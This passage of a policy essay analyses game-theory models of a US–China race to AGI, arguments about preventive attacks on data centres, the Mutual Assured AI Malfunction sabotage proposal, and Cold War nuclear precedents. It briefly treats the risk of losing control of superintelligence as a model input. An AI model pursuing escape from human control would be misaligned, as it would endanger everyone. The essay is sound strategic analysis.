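Even above the threshold, restraint depends on each country trusting the other. When c is 4, a country does better by keeping to the baseline only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. When c is 30, the required probability falls to 10%. Greater danger makes cooperation easier, but a country that is certain its rival will accelerate should accelerate too, however large c is. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

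They also consider a longer game in which the countries pick a pace and keep to it, with some chance of AGI arriving in each round. Until it arrives, they earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose c is 2, which made the single-round game a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint is stable as long as the baseline pace earns a country at least about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 1. So restraint becomes harder as AGI seems closer. It's unclear why the careful country would earn more in the meantime, since a faster developer might well have better products to sell.

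### Why a shared catastrophe might not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at a later point in the race, when each of two states could deploy AGI and must decide whether to do so first. More research time makes the AI more likely to be safe. A state that deploys a safe AI wins a prize, but if the AI is unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe, whichever deployed it.

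Suppose the prize is worth 10, deployment costs 1, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 for each state. The first state to deploy can expect half of 10, minus half of 20, minus 1, or −6. If it lets its rival deploy first, it cannot win the prize but still faces the same risk of catastrophe, so it can expect −10. It therefore deploys, even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI.

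If the catastrophe is ten times worse, going first is worth −96 and going second is worth −100. The gap is still 4, so the decision is the same. The expected loss from the catastrophe is equal in both cases and cancels out, so in this model a worse catastrophe does not delay deployment.

In the first example, a state would deploy if the prize was worth more than 2, because half the prize would then exceed the cost of deployment. But it would expect to come out ahead only if the prize was worth more than 22. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe costs 200, the region stretches from 2 to 202.

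Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In the AGI race, waiting does not protect a state from a rival's mistake.

The effect is worse if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state believes its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 20, going first would be better than going second even if the prize were worth nothing. A larger catastrophe would make that state hurry more. Tan thinks a limited AI disaster, which some people hope would frighten governments into cooperating, could therefore speed up the race.

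### Why the two models disagree

Abraham and colleagues find that enough danger can make restraint stable, while Tan finds that danger makes no difference. The two results are mathematically consistent, and the cancellation behind Tan's result also appears in the RAND table. If the rival accelerates, both of a country's options include the cost c, so c cancels out and accelerating is better by 3 whether c is 2 or 4. So the danger can restrain a country only if it thinks its rival might hold back.

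Tan explains that the RAND model describes countries choosing whether to start racing, whereas in Tan's own model the race is under way and each state assumes its rival is accelerating. Tan compares going first with going second, but leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys yet.

That possibility changes the answer. Suppose each state gets 0 for now if both wait. In the first example, deploying is worth −6, so a state should wait if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will wait too. If the catastrophe is a loss of 200, a chance of just over 4% is enough. Danger restrains states here, as it does in the RAND model. Tan's result is best read as a warning about what happens once trust has gone completely, not as proof that fear of catastrophe can never slow a race.

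Both models also assume that a state can't reduce the danger by holding back alone. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, a state that pauses may still win safely if its lead is large enough. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. If the states think that losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, both will pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both will race. In an intermediate case, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.

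A small change to the RAND example has a similar effect. If the danger lowers payoffs by 4 when one country accelerates and by 8 when both do, a country facing an accelerating rival now gets −2 by keeping to the baseline and −3 by accelerating too, so it should hold back whatever its rival does. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much safer the world would be if only one of two rivals were rushing, a factual question that can't be answered with the models. The world might not be much safer if one badly made AGI is enough to ruin everyone, but it could be a lot safer if the pressure of a close contest causes most of the mistakes.

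*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but in a single round each country does best by sabotaging the other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the rivalry worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can support restraint. Once Root includes risks that build up over time, he agrees with them that shared dangers could make cooperation possible.

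### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes penalizing only the state that deploys unsafe AGI. This penalty doesn't cancel, because it appears on only one side of the comparison. The right penalty is twice the harm the catastrophe would do to each state, because a planner who cared about both states would count the harm to both. In the first example, the penalty would be 40, and a state would wait until the prize was worth 42.

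Nobody could collect a penalty after a global catastrophe, so developers would have to deposit the money in advance and lose it if they deployed AI without independent safety certification. Tan concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller sum would still encourage some delay, and full liability might work for survivable disasters. But it's hard to see who would enforce the penalty against the United States or China.

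The other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser is sure to receive part of the benefits, going first matters less. But in the example, the loser would need about 48% of the prize to close the suicide region, and the figure gets closer to half as the catastrophe gets worse. The winner would also have to keep its promise once it was strong enough to break it. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the UN's nuclear agency, models a bargain that could start earlier, in which the leading state shares other technical discoveries if the state behind gives up one kind of technology.

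A model of companies supports the idea that competition for the prize causes much of the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three laboratories moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and about 4% under the rule. Two changes to the model close that gap: removing the contest for commercial leadership, and making each laboratory account for the danger it imposes on the others. Removing the contest closes more than 90% of the gap if it is done first, and 65% when averaged over both orders.

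These figures come from a scenario, not measurements, and the 75% is an input to the model. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%. One laboratory slowing down alone also achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. If all the laboratories published their discoveries immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, because none of them could get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about knowledge. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a leader a reason to hurry only if it can keep its lead, which it can't do when rivals receive all its discoveries.

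Gan also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to slow down together. That is closer to the RAND result than to Tan's.

### Assumptions that could change the answer

Most of these models treat each country as a single player with a single set of interests. In the RAND model, governments direct their companies' choices, although companies have built most of today's frontier AI for their own reasons. A country's interests may also differ from its leader's. For example, winning might be worth 10 to a country but 20 to its president, because AGI would also help the president stay in power. If both leaders think this way, the gain from accelerating alone in the RAND example rises from 3 to 6, and a danger of 4, which was enough to make restraint stable for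 the countries, is too small to do so for their leaders. The prospect of unchecked power at home could therefore cause a race that neither population would want.

Assuming only two players affects some results more than others. Tan argues that the catastrophe would still cancel out with more states, since all of them would suffer it. But a coordination game becomes harder when each state has to trust several others, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra competitors usually increase the danger.

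In the RAND and Tan models, AGI arrives at one moment and settles the contest, which is also doubtful. If useful abilities instead arrive gradually, and armies take years to turn them into weapons, a state that falls behind has time to respond. The United States and China may not even be pursuing the same goal. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States concentrates more on building the most advanced models, and China on using models throughout its economy.

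The race in these models results mainly from the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. If the loser in the RAND example could copy the winner's work and end up with 6 instead of 0, a country would gain only 1.2 by accelerating alone. Even a danger of 2 would then make restraint stable. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that being second might sometimes be better than being first, which would completely change the incentives.

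Governments may not see it that way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models states that care about their lead over a rival, so the rival's progress counts as a loss. If a country in the RAND example valued second place at −10 because it expected the winner to dominate it, the gain from accelerating alone would be 6, and a danger of 4 would no longer deter it.

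## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AGI?

A country that expects to lose a race to AGI could attack its rival's data centres instead of trying to go faster. Most of the models above leave out that option, but research on preventive war covers it. That research starts from the puzzle of why states fight at all. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer.

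### Why states fight over future power

In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon tried to explain why countries fight when a bargain would leave both better off. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each can expect 40 from a war, so any split that gives each of them more than 40 is better for both. Fearon argued that they might still fight because each has reasons to exaggerate its strength, which makes it hard to agree on a split, or because they can't trust each other to keep the bargain.

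States find it hardest to trust each other when power is shifting, because a state that will be stronger later can't bind itself now not to exploit its strength. Researchers call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explained how it can cause a war when the shift in power is large and rapid. Such a war can happen even if each side knows everything about the other, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*.

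Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods, and one of them is declining. A war now would settle who gets everything in both periods. The declining state would win with probability p1 if it fought now and p2 if it fought later, and a war would cost it c. It can therefore expect 2p1 − c from fighting now. If it waits, the most its rival can offer in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period the rival only has to offer what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is p2 − c, or nothing if that is negative. So the declining state fights now if

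2p1 − c > 1 + max(0, p2 − c)

| p1 | p2 | c | Fight now | Wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Peace |

In the top row, if war also costs the rival 0.1, the rival can expect 0.3 from it, so both states would be better off with a deal that gave the declining state 1.6 and the rival 0.4. But the rival would have to promise to hand over 0.6 in the second period, when the declining state could no longer gain anything by fighting. The declining state doesn't believe the promise, so it attacks.

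The middle row has a smaller shift in power. As long as the declining state could still gain something by fighting later, it attacks now only if the drop in its chance of winning is greater than its current chance of losing. Here the drop is 0.3 and the chance of losing is 0.4, so it waits. The cost of war doesn't affect this comparison, because it would be the same whether the state fought now or later.

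The bottom row has the same shift in power as the top one, but the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons. When war costs 1, no shift in power is large enough to cause a war, because even certain victory would be worth only 2 − 1 = 1, which the state can get by waiting.

This changes if the state fears for its survival. Suppose being destroyed would mean a further loss of 2, and the rival will destroy the state if it wins a war now, or later, once it is strong enough. With the numbers in the bottom row, attacking is worth 1.6 − 1 − 0.4, or 0.2. Waiting brings 1 in the first period and −2 in the second, or −1 in total, so the state attacks despite the nuclear retaliation.

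The state attacks only if it thinks retaliation would be less terrible than what its rival plans. If the harm from war were 3 instead of 1, attacking would be worth −1.8 and the state would wait. It would also wait if it thought the rival was less than 40% likely to use its later strength to destroy the state.

Survival can mean different things to a country and its leader. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers what China might fear from an American superintelligence, and counts both the removal of the Communist Party and the loss of China's great-power status as disempowerment. Most Chinese people could survive a change of government, but the leader might face prison or death. A leader whom nobody can overrule might therefore start a war that the population would rather avoid.

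### What the example leaves out about AGI

For AGI, the first period is the time before the rival has it and the second is the time after. The example assumes that a successful war ends the rivalry for good, but destroying data centres might only delay the rival by a few years. The attacker would then face the same decision again, against an angrier opponent with more reason to hide its work. An attack that only delays the rival is therefore worth much less than the example suggests.

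The declining state may also have a third choice. In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. Sabotaging American progress would then be self-defeating, and China would do better to spy on it.

Finally, p2 is a guess about a technology that nobody has used in war. It could be close to zero if AGI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and almost as high as p1 if it didn't.

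### Could AGI defeat nuclear weapons?

Neither the United States nor China can conquer the other today, because each has second-strike capability, the ability to destroy the other's cities even after absorbing a nuclear attack. AGI could give one of them a decisive strategic advantage only by removing the other's second-strike capability or making it irrelevant.

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* summarises the argument that the first country with superintelligence would use it to build still better AI, improve its hacking and cyber defences, plan battles and speed up weapons research. Together, these advances might leave even a nuclear-armed adversary unable to resist. Some of the analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence.

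In his 2025 chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI would let a state confidently disarm a well-prepared opponent. The attacker would have to find and destroy the opponent's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. However intelligent an AI system was, it would have no data for reliably estimating the chance of success. The defender could also make the task much harder by using decoys or moving its forces at random, since an AI system can't predict a random event, such as a coin toss, without detailed information about it.

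A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons seems easier, but a government can disconnect those systems from outside networks. The damage would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike. The opponent could build more missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its weapons by some other route. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

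Fearon uses North Korea to show how little wealth and population count against nuclear weapons. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet no one can safely invade it. The United States has thousands more warheads but hasn't been able to make Kim Jong Un stop his weapons programme. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker.

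Delaney similarly expects that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads working. Coates, whose definition of a decisive strategic advantage Patell and Guest use, also thinks that sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to provide one.

The obvious reply is that people can't foresee what a superintelligence would invent. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon, anticipating a similar objection, accepts that nuclear deterrence would fail if AGI made it possible to control the minds of another country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our five worst problems. If we assume that AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, he says, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build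 it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right. But it doesn't show how AGI could defeat a nuclear arsenal, and Fearon gives specific reasons why the known ways would probably fail. A government that took the comparison seriously would still have no idea how long it had before its deterrent stopped working.

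Fearon also accepts that AI could bring dangerous changes. If it made a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, it could start a costly nuclear build-up, and in a crisis each side might worry more that the other was about to strike. AGI could also help a country seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent valued but would not risk destruction to keep. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AI improved China's ability to hit American forces in the region. One side might also disable the other's military networks while protecting its own, which would give it a great short-term advantage. Yet he guesses that once several states had AGI, it would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire.

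The dispute matters for preventive war because secure nuclear weapons discourage it in two ways. They let their owner retaliate severely against an attacker, and they give a country that falls behind in AI less reason to attack, because it can still defend itself. To attack, a country that is behind would therefore have to believe that nuclear weapons deter attacks now but soon won't, and it would have to act while its rival's weapons still worked.

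### How likely is an attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), examines how states would behave if AGI seemed likely to have these effects, whether or not it really would. The paper's four variables, listed in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), correspond closely to the terms in the example.

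- The expected shift in the balance of power is the fall from p1 to p2. Its speed and permanence matter as well as its size.
- The effectiveness of preventive action affects p1. States could choose sabotage or missile strikes instead of a full war, and these might work better or worse.
- The cost of preventive action is c, and includes retaliation.
- The perceived inevitability of conflict is the chance that the rival will attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger.

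They apply the variables to three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks, a broader category that can include acts short of war.

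During the American nuclear monopoly, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it got the bomb. A state with a monopoly on AGI might similarly be more dangerous than one that is behind. It would know what the technology could do, so it would not be starting a war based on a forecast. It might also have better weapons and defences, which would make an attack more likely to succeed and reduce the harm from retaliation.

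If Burdette and Demelash are right, winning the race wouldn't end the danger of war, because the winner would have a new reason to attack anyone who was catching up. The policy debate also covers attacks to stop a rival from reaching AGI first. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has discussed American strikes on Chinese data centres in response to a surprise breakthrough that brought China to AGI, or close to it, before the United States.

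Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman are more worried about a race. Their paper *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the beliefs that would make a country race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a rival that understood this would have good reason to attack before the other country built it.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give reasons both for and against expecting an attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it's hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take that risk again to avoid being dominated. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's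 leading AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

These writers disagree less about how states would behave than about what leaders will believe. Katzke and Futerman consider governments that understand what superintelligence could do and believe it is coming. Burdette and Demelash also find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think these will come quickly and last. Their low estimate of the odds of an attack therefore depends partly on leaders remaining unconvinced, or on AGI spreading through economies and armies slowly enough for others to catch up. Of these two protections, leaders' disbelief will probably weaken first as AI improves.

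Clark points out that advisers who tell government leaders how powerful AGI could be might help them prepare for it, but could also persuade them that they have to attack.

Burdette and Demelash's conclusion is a judgement based on scenarios, and nobody has attacked a country to stop it from building AGI. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear weapons programmes, usually in countries much weaker than China or the United States.

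### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some people think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, with anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They also proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

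Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The argument is that a state has cause to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Other states would therefore try to stop the project, and a government that expected this would have little reason to race ahead. In Tan's model, a state could respond to a rival's unsafe AI only by deploying its own first. MAIM adds the option of stopping the rival.

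Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' situation, and that governments should make it more stable. Delaney separates these claims because someone could accept the first, which is a prediction, and still think MAIM would be a terrible way to keep the peace. He divides the prediction into three steps and gives his own estimate of each, assuming that the United States is ahead.

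| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development significantly. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and they leave out successful deterrence. If the United States held back because it expected sabotage, China would never have to attack. MAIM's supporters would consider that the greatest success, but the second step would count as a failure.

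A major objection to MAIM is that states may not know when to act. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American AI development fairly well, but foreseeing its consequences is harder. He notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence. If they were wrong, China might watch the decisive work happen without recognising it. Rendall and colleagues add that analysts can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and that capability tests are often misleading. A sudden breakthrough could leave no time to respond, though Delaney thinks one is unlikely because progress has been fairly steady.

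There is also no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. A nuclear launch is a definite event, but a company can add chips and automate its research a little at a time, and no single step may seem worth a war. Delaney replies that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably send more aircraft if it were sure they wouldn't be shot down. A state could also begin with minor sabotage as a warning to its rival before doing anything worse.

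That works only if the rival understands the warning. Three RAND researchers assess the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Mazarr recalls their fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. Either side could mistake an ordinary technical failure for the start of an attack, or a routine data centre expansion for a final dash for superintelligence.

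They also doubt that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Delaney answers that computing power is still quite concentrated, and that moving it underground or spreading it out would take time and money. A rival could use that time to catch up. His answer will weaken if companies disperse their data centres for commercial reasons or governments protect them.

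The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate. Threatening to respond in kind might not deter a state losing the race, because it might gladly give up its own AI programme to destroy the leader's. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen in chess. The leader would have to threaten something worse than the loss of data centres, which makes a wider war more likely if deterrence fails. The leader might not know whom to punish after a covert attack, although attacks small enough to conceal would probably do less damage.

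Supporters can reply that fear of a wider war would make both sides negotiate. Delaney thinks most Americans would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. He also expects that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would agree to limit its own, which would make it easier for an American president to accept a joint slowdown. But a president might reject a slowdown to avoid looking weak, and if China kept building while it attacked, its actions would look like an attempt to win.

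Mazarr argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side knew that the other could still retaliate after a first strike, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side threatens to strike first, and the threat works only if the rival's AI programme remains vulnerable. A state that thought it could reach superintelligence before being attacked would also have a reason to hurry, because superintelligence might let it prevent the attack.

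MAIM depends on AI programmes staying vulnerable to attack. Delaney points out that its supporters should therefore want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can monitor progress. But weak security would also make model weights easier to steal, which conflicts with the proposal's aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

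Whether MAIM is worth these dangers depends on what would happen without it. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly escape human control unless countries slow down might accept a substantial risk of war to bring about a pause. They would have much less reason to take that risk if they thought developers could probably make AI safe.

### Promising not to use the advantage

A country could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not destroy them even if it could, a strategy Patell and Guest call restraint. They consider how the United States could reassure countries that fear it will "trample" them, meaning use AI to threaten their survival. The aim is to protect the United States from a war that would be disastrous even if it won.

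States usually make a promise believable by making a sacrifice that an insincere state wouldn't make, or by arranging a penalty for breaking the promise. AGI makes this harder because of what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that has become far richer and stronger. A government that secretly wanted to dominate the world could make the promise, wait until it had a decisive advantage, and break it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to.

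The type-shift problem is that a sincere government may not stay sincere. A new president may take office, or the current one may become more ambitious once domination looks achievable. A rival therefore has to trust both whoever controls the AI now and everyone who might control it later.

This problem is worse when one person makes the decisions. If an American president needed the consent of Congress, the courts and the armed forces to use AI against another country, a rival could be somewhat reassured, because persuading them all would be difficult. If AI had replaced the people who could refuse, a promise not to do so would be only as reliable as the president. Limits on a leader's power at home could therefore also reduce the risk of war, provided foreign governments could see that the limits were real.

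Developers could build the promise into the technology by training AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments. Delaney adds that such systems would have to block attempts to build new AI without the same rule, and he doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint. Rivals would also need some way to check that the systems had the rule and that the government had no secret copy without it. Patell and Guest look more broadly for "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. The most effective ones may depend on technologies that don't exist yet.

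They concede that full reassurance is probably out of reach if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to use it. But a real rival would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use it for conquest. In the earlier survival example, the declining state attacked only if it put the chance that its rival would destroy it above 40%. If it put the chance of each of these three things at 80%, given the ones before it, the combined chance would be about 51% and it would attack. At 70% each, the combined chance would be about 34% and it would wait. Imperfect reassurance could therefore be enough to prevent a war.

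The promise might not have to last forever, either. A rival that expected to catch up in ten years would only need to trust it for that long.

Patell and Guest warn that rivals may not separate private American AI companies from the US government, even if Washington thinks it has nothing to promise while those companies build the most advanced AI. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as a sign of American state power. This is evidence against Mueller's suggestion that doubts about Washington's control over private AGI might reassure Chinese leaders.

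### Making an attack less useful

The remaining approach is to prepare for a dangerous period without relying on a rival's promises or threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to help the United States avoid disaster whoever is ahead and keep its options open in a world with advanced AI, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also makes resilience central to competing in AI.

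Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI progress, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare society to withstand cyberattacks and engineered diseases. He thinks this would be enough because superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Neither country would then suddenly have a chance to dominate the other, or a reason to panic.

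The plan is less convincing if AI progress is sudden. Rendall and colleagues think an intelligence explosion may already be in its early stages, because AI companies rely so much on AI to write their code. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a sudden shift might still be tempted to attack. But preparations against sabotage would still be useful in that case, while a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep.

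In the example, resilience lowers p1. If better protection reduced an attack's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5 in the top row of the table, attacking would be worth 0.9 and waiting 1, so the state would wait even if neither side trusted the other.

Protection is expensive, though. Governments and companies have to pay for it in advance, and spare facilities and stricter security can slow down their AI research. Mueller points out that protecting only some of the industry may achieve little, because an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. If the attack is cheap, a state may try it even when it will probably fail.

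A rival that saw the United States moving its data centres underground might decide it had to attack before the work was finished. It might also suspect that the United States planned to race in secret. Hidden and dispersed data centres are harder to inspect, so protecting them this way could make it harder to verify an agreement to slow down.

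## What the Cold War nuclear race shows about racing and preventive war

Nobody has raced to build AGI before, so people on every side of the argument compare it to the race for nuclear weapons. The commission that advised Congress to fund an AGI programme took the Manhattan Project as its model. Frelinger and Mueller based their strategy for getting through an AGI race on the measures that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a commentary that restates the Manhattan Trap argument, uses the same rivalry as a warning against racing at all. Most of these comparisons draw on seven episodes.

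### Racing a bomb that Germany wasn't building

The physicists who alerted Franklin Roosevelt to atomic weapons in 1939 feared that Germany would get them first. German scientists had just discovered nuclear fission, and Germany controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. The Montreal Review's *Nuclear Counterintuition* describes fear of a German bomb as the motive for the whole Manhattan Project. If Germany did build one, an American bomb might at least deter Hitler from using it.

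Germany wasn't close to building a bomb. In 1942, as the Americans began building factories the size of towns for their own bomb, the German army concluded that one would come too late to affect the war. It handed the work to civilian researchers, who never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Allies found this out in late 1944, when an American intelligence team read the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg.

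The discovery that Germany had no significant bomb programme hardly slowed the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory when he learned this, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the United States used the bomb on Japan, which it didn't think had a nuclear programme.

People cite the American race against Germany for the atomic bomb to argue that a country can race a rival that isn't racing. That is a fair warning about AGI, since Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. But American leaders couldn't have known in 1942 what Germany was doing, and a Nazi bomb would have been terrible enough to justify a large effort to build one first. Their failure to reconsider once the evidence changed is much harder to defend. By then the project had an enormous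 workforce and a new purpose. An AGI project that a government started to beat China might be just as hard to stop.

### Preventive war and the American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until August 1949. Its leaders knew that the monopoly would end but misjudged when. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within weeks.

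Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a history of preemptive and preventive attacks, reports that military planners were arguing for this as early as September 1945. Air force generals argued that the only defence against an atomic bomb was to hit the enemy first. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that the country needed either an enforceable world agreement against atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" in them. Winston Churchill was among the most hawkish figures outside the US government. Others, including the philosophers Bertrand Russell and James Burnham, wanted to use the monopoly to make Moscow accept international control. Many in this second group thought that if the pressure led to war, it would be better to fight before the Soviets had the bomb.

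Supporters of preventive war also tried to change what counted as aggression. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a report on the bombing of Japan, written mainly by General Orvil Anderson. The report argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building forces meant for America's destruction, so attacking those forces first is self-defence. The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini also wanted a new definition of aggression, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff marked those paragraphs for the president's attention. A government that feared a rival's AGI could use the same reasoning to call a training run an act of war.

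Such talk continued after the Soviet test. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews urged Americans to become "the first aggressor for peace". President Truman reprimanded him. The air force removed Anderson, by then head of the Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. When another senior official, Stuart Symington, sent Truman a strategy that could have ended in the atomic bombing of the Soviet Union, Truman called it "Top Secret malarky".

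Eisenhower took the idea more seriously. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb, he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of having to stay ahead indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some dictatorial form of government". In that case, he added, Americans might have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment. He raised the question again in meetings over the following year, but in January 1955 he approved a policy that ruled out preventive war. He remained willing to strike first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent.

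Eisenhower had a far stronger hand than Truman, as RAND's figures for the two arsenals show.

| Date | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| July 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| July 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1952–53 | About 1,000 | About 50 |
| 1955 | About 2,000 | 190 to 426 |

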